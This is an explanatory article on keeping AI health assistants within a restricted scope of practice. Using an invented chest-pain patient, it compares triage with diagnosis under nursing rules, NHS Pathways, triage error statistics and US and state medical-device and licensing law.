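# Keeping AI health assistants within a restricted scope of practice

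## What is a health assistant with a restricted scope?

A health assistant is software that converses with patients about their health. In 2026 it usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to reply in ordinary language. Some organisations restrict the assistant's scope of practice, a term from the health professions for the tasks that a statute, professional body or employer permits someone in a given role to do. A restricted assistant collects a patient's symptoms, judges how soon the patient needs care and from which service, and passes the case on. It does not tell the patient what is wrong or how to treat it.

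The arrangement has a human precedent in the nurses who answer telephone advice lines. They follow written protocols to send callers to an emergency department or a clinic, or tell them to stay at home. They do this without diagnosing, as Rausch points out in *Telephone triage nursing* (2023). Demand for something similar from software is large. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026).

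### Four activities that are easy to confuse

General health information is the same for every reader. For example, the *Chest pain* page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) lists the typical symptoms of heartburn, a strained muscle, anxiety, a chest infection and shingles, and warns readers not to diagnose themselves. Intake means collecting one patient's symptoms and history before a clinician decides anything. Triage is a judgement about how urgently a patient needs care. Its result, called the disposition, is a level of care and a time within which to get it. Users of NHS 111 online, England's digital triage service, don't get a diagnosis, but the NHS promises that "you will find out what help you need". Diagnosis means identifying the condition that a particular patient has.

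These categories are easy to confuse because the same sentence can belong to more than one of them. For example, the statement that a chest infection can cause fever, yellow mucus and pain when breathing in is plain information on a web page, but it comes very close to a diagnosis when it is sent as a reply to someone who has just typed those three symptoms.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets the boundary at "individualized medical advice". The term covers a specific diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and any management recommendation fitted to the patient, including treatment plans, medication, lifestyle changes, tests, referrals and other interventions. Referrals are hard to separate from triage, which also directs patients to care. Telephone nurses also give callers advice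 and a brief plan of care. A restricted scope may therefore stop at intake or extend to triage, depending on who sets it. The example that follows uses the wider scope.

### One patient with chest discomfort

Ruth, an invented 61-year-old patient, tells her health service's assistant on Sunday evening that her chest has felt tight on and off since Saturday. She asks whether it is her heart.

When a patient reports chest tightness, the assistant explains that it is software, that it will ask some questions to work out how soon someone should see her, and that a clinician will receive her answers. It may acknowledge that the tightness is worrying, but it must leave her question about the cause to the clinician. "This sounds like angina" and "this is probably a pulled muscle" are both diagnoses, and the second is more dangerous if it is wrong.

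*Red-flag questions* ask about symptoms or facts that signal possible serious illness, and they come before the rest of the history. On Dutch out-of-hours lines, nurses first check whether the caller's circulation is stable, and unstable vital signs trigger the highest urgency level, according to *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* (2020). Ruth's assistant asks whether the pain is there now and will not go away, whether it spreads to an arm, the neck, jaw, stomach or back, and whether she feels sweaty, sick, light-headed or short of breath. The NHS tells people with these signs to call 999. If Ruth says yes, the assistant should end the interview and tell her to call. The NHS also tells readers that they could be having a heart attack, and whoever deploys the assistant has to decide whether it may say that to a particular person.

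Ruth answers no to every question. A nurse on the telephone would have a little more information than a text assistant, which has only what Ruth types. Rausch gives the example of a caller who denies any trouble breathing but speaks in short phrases.

*History.* *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the chest pain protocol of the Netherlands Triage Standard, which continues with questions about the type of pain, its duration, severity, course and location, whether it radiates, and any other symptoms. Ruth reports a pressure in the middle of her chest, five out of ten, that comes on when she climbs the stairs and fades when she sits down. The assistant also asks about past illness, medicines and allergies. Ruth takes a tablet for blood pressure and asks whether to skip tonight's. The assistant may write the question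 down for the clinician and tell her it has done so, but answering it would be a recommendation on treatment.

*Disposition.* The Dutch protocol turns the answers into an urgency code from U1 to U5, and patients coded U1 or U2 should receive care within 60 minutes. Suppose Ruth's answers produce a U2. The assistant may tell her that a clinician should see her within the hour, where to go, and which changes mean she should call an ambulance instead. It must not explain the urgency by naming the disease her answers suggest, or tell her which tests she needs. Dutch triage assistants can depart from the code after consulting the general practitioner on duty. A software assistant similarly needs a person to take the doubtful cases.

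At *hand-over*, the clinician receives a summary. Many clinicians use a four-part note known as SOAP: the patient's own account (subjective), what someone has observed or measured (objective), the assessment and the plan. The assistant can fill in the first part. It can add almost nothing to the second because nobody has examined Ruth, and the clinician decides the assessment and plan. Some systems, including g-AMIE, a research system that Vedadi and colleagues built at Google, also draft the assessment and plan but show them only to the clinician. In these systems, the restriction applies to what reaches the patient. The model still works out possible diagnoses, so the software already contains the answer Ruth keeps asking for and has to withhold it from her.

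### Why organisations restrict scope, and what they give up

Licensing is the most direct reason to restrict a health assistant's scope. Diagnosing patients and planning their treatment are regulated activities in much of the world, and software holds no licence. Vedadi and colleagues start from the requirement that a licensed professional stays accountable for such decisions. A tool that its maker intends for diagnosis may also fall under medical device rules.

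Restricting an assistant's scope also affects who is liable. When a consumer tool gives advice with no clinician involved, responsibility for any harm lies somewhere among the developer, the deployer and the health care institution. Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that assigning it is difficult in practice. A restricted assistant leaves the diagnosis to a clinician, who is responsible for it. The organisation is still exposed to liability for whatever remains within the scope. If that includes triage, for example, the assistant could tell a patient to wait until Thursday without a clinician making that decision.

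A health assistant's mistakes can also cause harm, and Liu and Liu stress that people without clinical training often cannot check what a model tells them. They estimate that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. For example, the causes of chest pain range from a heart attack or a tear in the main artery to sore muscles and indigestion (Alotaibi, Body and colleagues, 2021, *Towards enhanced telephone triage for chest pain*), and the patient may be unable to tell them apart.

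An organisation that restricts its assistant gives up, first of all, the assistant's ability to give patients a useful answer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, the unrestricted relative of g-AMIE, on 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE took each patient's history by text chat up to five days before the appointment, then told the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Its list included the final diagnosis, taken from the medical record eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and the diagnosis was among the first three in 75%. A restricted assistant would not have told patients about any of these possibilities. But clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, and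 a physician watched every chat live and corrected errors with the patient straight afterwards. None of the physicians had to stop a conversation. The study is good evidence that a supervised model can offer patients a sensible list of possible diagnoses, but rather weak evidence about how a model would perform unsupervised.

The restriction also takes up clinicians' time, because one of them has to read every case. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) acknowledges that physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work found the task mentally demanding and that its long notes slowed them down. And a patient who gets no answer can still ask a chatbot that has no such restriction.

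### The products in use in 2026

Most of those chatbots come from large technology companies. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, compared five of them in April. ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare mainly explain the medical records or wearable-device data that users connect, by summarising them and picking out trends. Microsoft's Copilot Health also interprets laboratory results and has a directory for finding a clinician. Amazon's One Medical Health AI does more to arrange care, booking appointments and passing users to human providers. Verily Me, from Google's parent company Alphabet, has an assistant that advises on when to seek care, while licensed providers review users' records and make recommendations. Apple joined them on 15 November with a study app that answers health questions from cited medical research and, if the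 user agrees, from the user's own measurements (ABC News, *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study*, 2026).

Several companies say their consumer health products do not diagnose. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", in an announcement that also offers help with understanding recent test results. Patient.info's *Symptom checker* carries a notice that its AskPatient tool is for information and navigation and provides neither diagnosis nor personalised treatment advice. NowPatient's *Find Out What Your Symptoms Could Mean in Just 3 Minutes* also disclaims diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with its title. These statements describe a product's intended use and are not evidence of what it writes when a frightened person asks it a direct question.

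Intake and triage tools that report to clinicians form a smaller, less visible group, closer to the assistant in Ruth's case. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot. That figure measures the nurses' workload, not whether the calls ended up in the right place. Reimagine Care, a company that supports cancer patients between visits, pairs AI-supported triage with oncology nurses, according to *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026). In primary care, Pennic (2026) reports in *Novant Health Partners with K Health* that the hospital group Novant Health has placed an assistant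 named PatientGPT inside the patient-record system of a 24-hour virtual clinic.

### How to count triage errors

Judging a triage decision wrong requires a reference standard, meaning a later outcome or an expert judgement that settles how urgent the case was. Suppose 100 people with chest pain use an assistant, and 10 of them need urgent care by that standard.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need it | Total |
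|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Marked non-urgent | 1 | 54 | 55 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The one person who needed urgent care but was marked non-urgent is a case of under-triage. The 36 who were marked urgent without needing urgent care are cases of over-triage. Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the assistant marks urgent, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it marks non-urgent, here 54 of 90, or 60%. The positive predictive value is the share of cases marked urgent that are urgent, here 9 of 45, or 20%.

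The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common serious illness is among callers. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 2 callers in 100 need urgent care, the assistant correctly marks 1.8 people per 100 as urgent and wrongly marks 39.2, so the positive predictive value drops to about 4%. Serious illness is roughly this rare in ordinary practice if one counts only heart attacks and closely related conditions. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* (2022) gives their share among Dutch out-of-hours patients with chest pain as 1.5 to 3.6%.

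Real figures can be more lopsided than those in the table. Manten and colleagues followed 280 people who had telephoned an out-of-hours service in Alkmaar with chest pain. Within six weeks, 36 of them had a major event, defined as death or an urgent condition that caused the pain and required hospital treatment. The Dutch protocol had marked 35 of these 36 patients urgent, a sensitivity of 97.2%, but it had also marked 196 of the other 244 urgent, for a specificity of 19.7% and a positive predictive value of 15.2%. The 280 were only 22% of eligible callers and had received urgent codes more often than the rest, so specificity across all callers may well be higher. The sensitivity is based on only 36 events, and in an earlier regional evaluation the protocol underestimated the urgency of 27% of life-threatening cases.

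Missing few emergencies requires accepting some over-triage. How much is acceptable is still unsettled. Alotaibi and colleagues found no consensus on a tolerable level of over-triage or under-triage in emergency dispatch, although over-triage of chest pain exceeded 70% in some systems.

### Saying too much, and sending the patient to the wrong place

None of these measures shows whether the assistant stayed within its scope. If it had told Ruth that she probably had angina and should see a clinician within the hour, it would have triaged her correctly but breached its scope by naming a disease. It would have stayed within its scope if it had named no disease and recommended only an appointment later in the week, but that advice would have left her in danger.

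A reviewer can find a breach by reading the transcript, provided that the organisation has defined its limit clearly enough. Under-triage may leave a transcript that looks fine, and be discovered only when someone checks what happened to the patient. Preventing one of these failures does not prevent the other. A filter that removes every mention of a disease could also remove the warning about heart attacks that would have made Ruth call an ambulance.

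## Where is the line between judging urgency and diagnosing?

A nurse on an advice line can tell a caller with chest pain to get to an emergency department within the hour. Under many nursing rules, the same nurse may not add that the caller is probably having a heart attack. Regulators drew this line for people long before anyone wanted to apply it to software, and different regulators drew it in different places. The line now also matters for software. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that AI in the NHS App will direct patients to a general practitioner, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and should reach 200,000 people in its first year.

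### What nurses may conclude

BCCNM, the nursing regulator in British Columbia, allows registered nurses to make a *nursing diagnosis*, which identifies a condition as the cause of a patient's signs or symptoms. A *medical diagnosis* identifies a disease or disorder. For example, a nurse may diagnose and treat dangerously low blood sugar, but a physician or nurse practitioner diagnoses any disease causing it. The distinction isn't always clear, because the conditions nurses diagnose include anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that most patients would call an illness. Nurses with extra certification may also diagnose a few diseases, according to BCCNM's *Diagnosing and treating conditions autonomously*, updated in June 2026.

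Triage complicates this arrangement, because a nurse may need to act on a suspicion before anyone has confirmed it. To allow for this, employers in British Columbia may adopt a policy that lets registered nurses assess a patient and make a *provisional diagnosis* so that triage can start promptly. BCCNM insists that nobody treat it as a formal diagnosis of a disease, which only an authorised professional can give after personally assessing the patient.

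State laws in the United States do not let nurses diagnose, but Schmitt (2024), in *Telephone Home Care Advice*, a newsletter from a publisher of triage protocols, explains what telephone nurses can tell callers. When the protocol recommends home care for a child, the nurse should name the illness, for example by telling the parent that the symptoms are consistent with a mild viral cough. The nurse may agree with a caller who suspects head lice, if the symptoms match the protocol's criteria, and may use a diagnosis that a clinician has already made. But when the protocol recommends an emergency department, the nurse should not share a suspicion of appendicitis or pneumonia, since confirming it takes a physical examination and perhaps tests. Oddly, this means the nurse may name an illness when it is mild but must withhold the name when it is serious. The advice comes from a medical editor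 rather than a regulator.

Licensed practical nurses train for less time than registered nurses and work under direction. In Washington State, the Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission's *Can the licensed practical nurse perform triage or a Medical Screening Exam* allows them to perform triage if a registered nurse or another authorised practitioner directs them. They follow a standing order, an instruction that a practitioner has approved in advance, and must consult someone when a patient's situation falls outside it. The commission's *Telehealth/Telenursing For Registered Nurses* is stricter about telephone care, reserving complex decisions for registered nurses "even when driven by algorithm and protocol" and leaving practical nurses to gather information and educate patients. The two positions are compatible only if some triage involves no complex decisions, and it is hard to see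 how that could be true of chest pain. The stricter position contradicts an assumption that often appeals to software developers, that a good enough protocol removes the need for judgement.

California also treats telephone triage as work for licensed people. Its *Health and Safety Code Section 1348.8* (2023) requires a full-service health plan that offers medical advice by telephone to staff the service with registered nurses, physicians or physician assistants, and to have a physician on call whenever it advertises the service as available. The statute defines advice to include assessment and evaluation, so a nurse who decides only how soon a caller needs care is giving medical advice under the statute.

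### Staff without a clinical licence

Medical assistants are unlicensed staff who do clerical and simple technical work in clinics. In California they cannot diagnose, interpret test results or decide that a patient needs a test, according to the Medical Board of California's (2020) summary of the rules. UCSF's *Scope of Practice (SOP) Definitions* (2015), a guide for the university's clinics, quotes a state rule that also bars unlicensed staff from any task that "is invasive or requires assessment". The Healthforce Center at UCSF (2013) lists independent triage among the prohibitions.

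Much then depends on what "assessment" means, and the word has more than one meaning. California's rule for vocational nurses, as the state calls practical nurses, lets them carry out "basic assessment (data collection)". UCSF also quotes that rule, alongside a definition of telephone triage as assessment, prioritisation and referral. Asking Ruth how long her chest has felt tight is data collection, but deciding that her answer is worrying is assessment in the sense that the medical assistants' rule forbids.

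California's statute on health plans draws this line more precisely than any other rule discussed here. Unlicensed staff may ask callers questions on behalf of a licensed colleague, to help refer the caller to licensed staff. They may never use the answers to evaluate the caller's condition or decide when the caller needs to see a licensed professional. An assistant under the same restriction could take Ruth's history but could not tell her whether to go tonight or on Monday.

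The health insurer and care provider Kaiser Permanente has had repeated disputes over how this applies to scripts and algorithms. In 2003 legislators passed a law, over Kaiser's opposition, to stop health plans from using semi-automated systems that let non-medical staff make decisions affecting access to care, according to California Healthline's *Concerns About Kaiser Call Centers Prompt California Investigation*. In 2009 the state's Department of Managed Health Care investigated Kaiser's call centres, where unlicensed staff read from computerised scripts written by physicians and nurses. The department accepted the arrangement, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2009) listed the features that persuaded it. Staff told every caller that they were unlicensed. If a caller mentioned symptoms, the first script screened for emergencies, and anyone with an emergency symptom went straight to a registered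 nurse. Kaiser also audited calls and failed any in which staff gave inappropriate clinical advice. The department still doubted that anyone could remove all judgement from the process, "even if an automated and interactive voice messaging system were used".

The dispute has since moved from scripts to software. In April 2025 a health workers' union complained that Kaiser's clerical staff in Southern California were putting scripted questions to mental health patients while an algorithm scored the answers. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) reported that the state had not explicitly cited Kaiser for the practice at that point. The same union, NUHW (2026), complained in July about an online questionnaire for anxiety and depression in Northern California, which has 15 multiple-choice questions. The union tried it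 four times with answers of different severity and says that a recommendation for care appeared within seconds each time, too fast for any clinician to have read the answers. Kaiser had written that a health care professional reviews such answers. These are one side's allegations in a long labour conflict. If they are accurate, the software is using patients' answers to decide what care they need, which the statute forbids unlicensed staff to do.

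### How NHS Pathways lets call handlers triage

In England, by contrast, people with no clinical background answer and triage most NHS 111 calls, using a decision support system called NHS Pathways. Other countries typically give this work to nurses, according to *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*. The system also supports NHS 111 online and half of England's ambulance services, and handles more than 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*.

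The call handler, whose title is health advisor, reads out questions in an order that clinicians have fixed. NHS Digital's *How it works* describes three modules:

- *Module 0* deals with immediate threats to life. The health advisor asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. If the answers are serious enough, the system triggers an ambulance and the questions stop.
- *Module 1* starts from a picture of a body. The health advisor picks the area of the main or worst symptom, and each answer then determines the next question. If the caller has no single worst symptom, the health advisor should ask a clinician for advice.
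- *Module 2* is open only to trained clinicians, who use it to check earlier assessments or take over calls that have become too complex.

Module 0 also has a shortcut for callers who name their own emergency, such as a heart attack, stroke or anaphylaxis. The designers included the shortcut because callers who name these well-known conditions are often right.

The questions in Module 1 run from more to less serious. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that questioning continues until the answers leave a relevant symptom, related to some condition, that the system cannot safely exclude. The system then assigns a code for the level of care. A short interview therefore suggests a more serious problem, and the NHS tells users of the online version that more questions usually mean a less serious one. If Ruth telephoned, the health advisor would first establish that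 she was conscious and breathing, then choose the chest on the body picture. Suppose the fourth question asked whether the tightness came on with effort, and her yes meant that the system could not exclude a heart problem. The interview would end there with an urgent disposition, without anyone having decided that she had a heart problem or asked about the dozen milder explanations further down the list.

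Official descriptions firmly deny that this is diagnosis. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* calls the product "not a diagnostic system" but also describes it as making "a clinical triage decision". When a critic called the system's output a "non-clinical assessment", Peter Fox, writing as its clinical director, objected in a letter to the magazine *Pulse* that clinicians had written the content and an independent clinical group had approved it. Practice may be looser than the official line. HUC, a company that runs NHS 111 services, tells the public in *How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action* that in the simplest cases a patient may receive "a working diagnosis". This resembles Schmitt's advice to American nurses, which also keeps the name for mild cases.

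### Is triage diagnosis under another name?

There is a good argument that all these rules describe a distinction that does not exist in anyone's reasoning. Chest tightness on the stairs is urgent only because it may be heart disease. Someone who had never heard of heart disease could not have written the question about exertion. The stopping rule in NHS Pathways explicitly refers to conditions that the answers cannot exclude. The Dutch study *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* found that telephone triagists came to conclusions "without considering in sufficient detail different causes for a symptom", and counted this as a failing. If good triage means considering causes, a triagist who did no diagnostic thinking would be a bad one. Even the union that wants Kaiser to return triage to licensed therapists says the therapists' old telephone assessments included a preliminary diagnosis.

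Some legal definitions are wide enough to support this view. California's *Business and Professions Code section 2038* defines diagnosis to include any undertaking, by any method, to establish "whether a person is suffering from any physical or mental disorder". Asking Ruth whether the pain spreads to her jaw, to find out whether she is having a heart attack, fits that wording rather well. Section 2052 of the same code makes it an offence to diagnose without authorisation, with penalties that include a fine of up to $10,000. Yet the state also requires health plans to have nurses assess callers, so it evidently does not treat every question of this sort as the practice of medicine.

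Patients can also infer something about their condition from a disposition. Any adult with chest pain who is told "Go to an emergency department now" can tell that the cause may be serious. A disposition may even include a remark such as "your symptoms sound urgent", which Haimi and Wheeler (2024), in *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians*, accept as a way to inform patients and motivate them to follow the advice. Ruth would rightly leave such a conversation believing that something may be wrong with her heart.

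But judging urgency needs much less certainty than naming a cause. Let *p* be the probability that a caller has a dangerous condition, *h* the harm of missing it and *c* the harm of a needless urgent visit. Sending the caller is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *h*). If missing the condition is 49 times as bad as a needless visit, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 2%. A nurse who puts Ruth's chance of a dangerous heart problem at 10% should therefore send her at once, even though the nurse would be wrong nine times in ten if she told patients like Ruth that they had one. The nurse does have to consider heart disease, but only to decide whether it is unlikely enough to ignore.

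Haimi and Wheeler describe a similar division between professions, in which nurses estimate urgency and rule it out by recognising patterns, while doctors practising telephone medicine diagnose at a distance. The 15 Israeli physicians they interviewed, who worked on a children's telephone service, named diagnosing from a distance as one of their main difficulties. Under American hospital law, too, triage alone doesn't determine whether a patient has an emergency. A 1986 federal statute entitles everyone who comes to an emergency department to a medical screening exam for that purpose, and the commission's *Can the registered nurse triage a patient* places that exam beyond initial triage.

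Telling patients they can wait may come closer to a diagnosis than telling them to seek care now. Of the Dutch chest pain callers whom Manten and colleagues followed, 12.9% had a major event. The share was barely higher among those marked urgent, so patients learned almost nothing new from an urgent code. Among the 49 marked non-urgent, the share was only 2%. That figure rests on a single event, but it suggests that when a protocol over-triages heavily, an urgent code is weak evidence of disease, whereas a non-urgent code is fairly strong evidence against it.

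An Ontario court reached much the same conclusion by a different route. Ontario law restricts telling a person that a disease or disorder is the cause of their symptoms when the speaker can reasonably foresee that the person will rely on it. The College of Kinesiologists of Ontario's *Practice Guideline Interpretation of the Controlled Act of Communicating a Diagnosis* (2014) gives the full wording and notes that it often confuses professionals. *Communicating a Diagnosis* (Steinecke, 2013) describes the first court decision to interpret it. A massage therapist named Spurrell had caused a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, while giving a client acupuncture. The client came back the next day with trouble breathing. Spurrell told her that she probably had a muscle spasm and was unlikely to have a pneumothorax, and played down the option of going to hospital. The court held that telling the client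 she probably did *not* have a disease was communicating a diagnosis. The client had relied on the statement, because it discouraged her from seeking care.

Ontario's rule also provides the best defence of the line as a whole. Steinecke stresses that professionals may still form an impression, because the rule covers only what they communicate. On this view, triage can involve thinking about diseases without crossing the line. British Columbia's provisional diagnosis works in the same way. Both rules ensure that when a patient hears the name of a disease and acts on it, someone with the authority to give that name is answerable for it.

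NHS Pathways also has stronger accountability than it first appears to. The health advisor does not weigh possible diseases, because registered clinicians did that when they wrote the questions, and senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges scrutinise the result. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways Clinical Enquiries Management Process* gives the team 24 hours to supply a fix or a workaround if the content may have caused a death or serious injury and the risk is urgent. A caller can also reach a clinician, who may combine the system's guidance with clinical knowledge, as *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* describes. An assistant built on a language model weighs possible diseases during the conversation, in words that nobody approved beforehand. In principle, it can follow a rule about communication as well as a health advisor does, but the accountability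 argument is weaker for the assistant unless a clinician is accountable for each disposition it gives.

The line between judging urgency and diagnosing therefore exists as a rule about speech and responsibility, but it mostly doesn't describe how anyone reasons. An assistant forbidden to consider diseases would be worse at triage. A restriction on what it tells patients can work, as long as the people enforcing it can agree on which sentences count as diagnosis.

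### Eight replies to one patient

Suppose Ruth, whose chest tightens on the stairs and eases when she sits down, asks the assistant again what is wrong with her. The table lists eight invented replies and how three sets of rules for people would treat each one, based on a reading of the rules rather than a regulator's rulings.

| Reply | Call staff without a licence | US nurse following a protocol | Ontario professional who may not diagnose |
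|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the tightness spread to your arm, neck or jaw?" | Yes; in California, only on behalf of licensed staff | Yes | Yes |
| "Chest tightness can come from the heart, the lungs, the stomach or a muscle." | Only if a script includes it | Yes | Yes |
| "A clinician should see you within the hour." | England yes, California no | Yes | Yes |
| "Tightness that comes on when you climb stairs can be a sign of angina." | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
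| "I think you have angina." | No | No | No |
| "This sounds like a strained muscle." | No | Only after triage to home care | Unclear |
| "This is not your heart." | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| "Skip tonight's blood pressure tablet." | No | Only if a protocol or standing order covers it | Outside this rule |

Health systems differ most over who may tell a patient "a clinician should see you within the hour". NHS 111 employs thousands of people to give callers that kind of answer, while California forbids a health plan's unlicensed staff to decide how soon someone needs to be seen. An organisation that borrows its scope from one of these models should know which one it has chosen. Vedadi and colleagues count referrals as individualized medical advice, so a strict rater could mark such a reply as a breach even though it names no disease.

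Raters are likely to disagree most about the sentence linking tightness on the stairs to angina. It is worded as a general fact, but the assistant chose it because Ruth had just mentioned the stairs, and she will hear it as an answer. Steinecke would probably allow it, since he advises that a dietitian may tell a client that their symptoms are consistent with diabetes and that they should see their doctor as soon as possible, but may not say "I think you have diabetes". The difference is small for the client, who hears the word diabetes either way, but the permitted version sends them to someone who can settle the question. Schmitt's advice weighs against the sentence, since a nurse who suspects an emergency should give only the disposition and the need for urgent evaluation. A rater trained on an American nurse line and one trained in Ontario could therefore score the same transcript differently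 without either being careless.

Telling Ruth she has strained a muscle is difficult to judge for another reason. The Ontario court thought that a muscle spasm may not be a disease or disorder, so a rater who looks only for disease names would pass the reply. A rater who considers what Ruth will do next would fail it, because a person who believes she has pulled a muscle goes to bed instead of seeing a doctor. "This is not your heart" names an organ but no disease, so a filter that searches for diagnoses could easily miss it, though the decision against Spurrell suggests that it is also a breach. "I think you have angina" is a more obvious breach, but it would at least send Ruth to a doctor.

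The same sentence can deserve a different score in a different context. An American nurse may tell a parent that a cough sounds viral after the protocol has ruled out every reason for a visit, but would be reckless to say so in the first minute of the call. Raters therefore need to see the whole conversation and the disposition, not just a single reply. They could then apply the three conditions that Steinecke draws from the Ontario rule: whether the reply told the patient something they did not already know, whether it labelled a disease as the cause of the symptoms, and whether the patient would probably rely on it in deciding about care. The second condition would have to cover ruling out a disease as well as naming one to catch replies such as "this is not your heart".

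Ontario's rule on diagnosis doesn't cover telling a patient to skip a tablet, so a ban on naming diseases is not enough to define the limit. The instruction "keep taking your tablets as prescribed until the clinician calls you" is harder to judge. It repeats what the patient's own doctor has told her, and many nurses would regard it as the only safe thing to say. But it also answers a question about treatment when nobody has examined her and her blood pressure may be unusually low that night.

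## What does the law require of AI tools that talk to patients?

A company that uses software to do a triage nurse's job has to comply with two bodies of law. *Licensing law* sets out who may practise a health profession, and in the United States each state writes its own. *Medical device law* regulates products, mainly according to what their makers intend them to do.

An AI tool can comply with federal device rules and still break state law. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, runs a pilot called TEMPO that lets companies collect real-world data without the authorisation a device normally needs before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. Illinois bans AI from delivering psychotherapy unless a licensed clinician supervises it, so a company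 that ran such calls there without that supervision could break state law even with the FDA's permission.

### Why the American exemption stops at the patient

US federal law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016 Congress removed some software from this definition, including certain *clinical decision support*, which helps professionals make decisions about patients. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

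- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

An assistant that makes recommendations to Ruth cannot qualify for the exemption, because she is not a health care professional. The exemption is meant for users who can check the software's reasoning, which most patients can't do. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and its examples include a calculator that works out insulin doses for people with diabetes.

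Software can count as a medical device even if only clinicians see its output. At a March town hall (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), agency staff explained that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is therefore a device. An assistant that gave a nurse an urgent code for Ruth would probably be one too, although the staff added that not every 24-hour prediction makes software a device.

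A list of possible diagnoses that a doctor can review without time pressure has a much better chance of qualifying, even if a language model wrote it. American device law can therefore be less strict about a draft diagnosis than about an urgency code, whereas a restricted scope of practice would be stricter about the diagnosis.

### Symptom checkers and wellness products

Many devices never face FDA review because the agency uses *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it chooses not to enforce the requirements for products it considers low-risk. One of the FDA's examples is software that asks users about their symptoms in a questionnaire and recommends a type of health care facility, which is close to what Ruth's assistant does. Another is software that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise users on when to see a professional. The FDA therefore chooses not to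 enforce its requirements for some software that names diseases to patients, so a scope breach is not necessarily a device violation.

It is less clear whether a free conversation with a language model counts as a questionnaire. The only dated entry on the list is from August 2016, before such models existed. The FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online guide for developers, says the agency will probably focus on software that analyses a particular patient's data and gives specific outputs for diagnosis or treatment. A model that reads Ruth's account and picks a disposition arguably fits this description. But the guide's examples are radiotherapy planning and image analysis, which are very different from telling someone to visit an urgent care clinic. A developer who wants to stay within the FDA's discretion would be safer with fixed questions and a fixed set of dispositions.

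The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, sets out a separate route for low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example by tracking sleep or exercise. An assistant that asks about chest tightness falls outside the policy because it deals with possible illness. The policy matters more for assistants that read data from wearable devices. Much like a restricted scope of practice, it allows a wellness product to notify users that seeing a professional could help, as long as the notice does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

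None of this guidance is binding, and the FDA is reconsidering how to treat generative AI, which writes its own replies. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that poses 26 questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests tighter controls for tools that talk to patients, who are less able to spot errors, according to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). By November the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). For now, developers have to work from the January guidance and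 the older list.

### State laws on software that acts like a clinician

Only humans can hold a medical licence in California, according to a state advisory quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), so passing an exam would not make an AI system's diagnoses lawful there. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids AI developers and deployers to use titles, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The ban covers both the product's behaviour and its advertising, so an assistant that introduced itself to a patient as "Dr. Lee" would be a problem even if its medical advice were flawless.

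Other states have concentrated on mental health. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises several of their laws. Illinois bans unsupervised AI therapy and forbids AI to make treatment decisions without a licensed clinician's supervision. Nevada bars AI systems from presenting themselves as mental health providers or replacing clinicians in behavioural health. Utah requires providers to disclose their use of AI in patient communications, and patients must know when they are talking to a bot. The law firm Dechert reports that Tennessee has also restricted AI in mental health care. An assistant that only asks a patient about low mood and passes the answers to a therapist should comply with these laws, but one that also comforts and counsels the patient may not.

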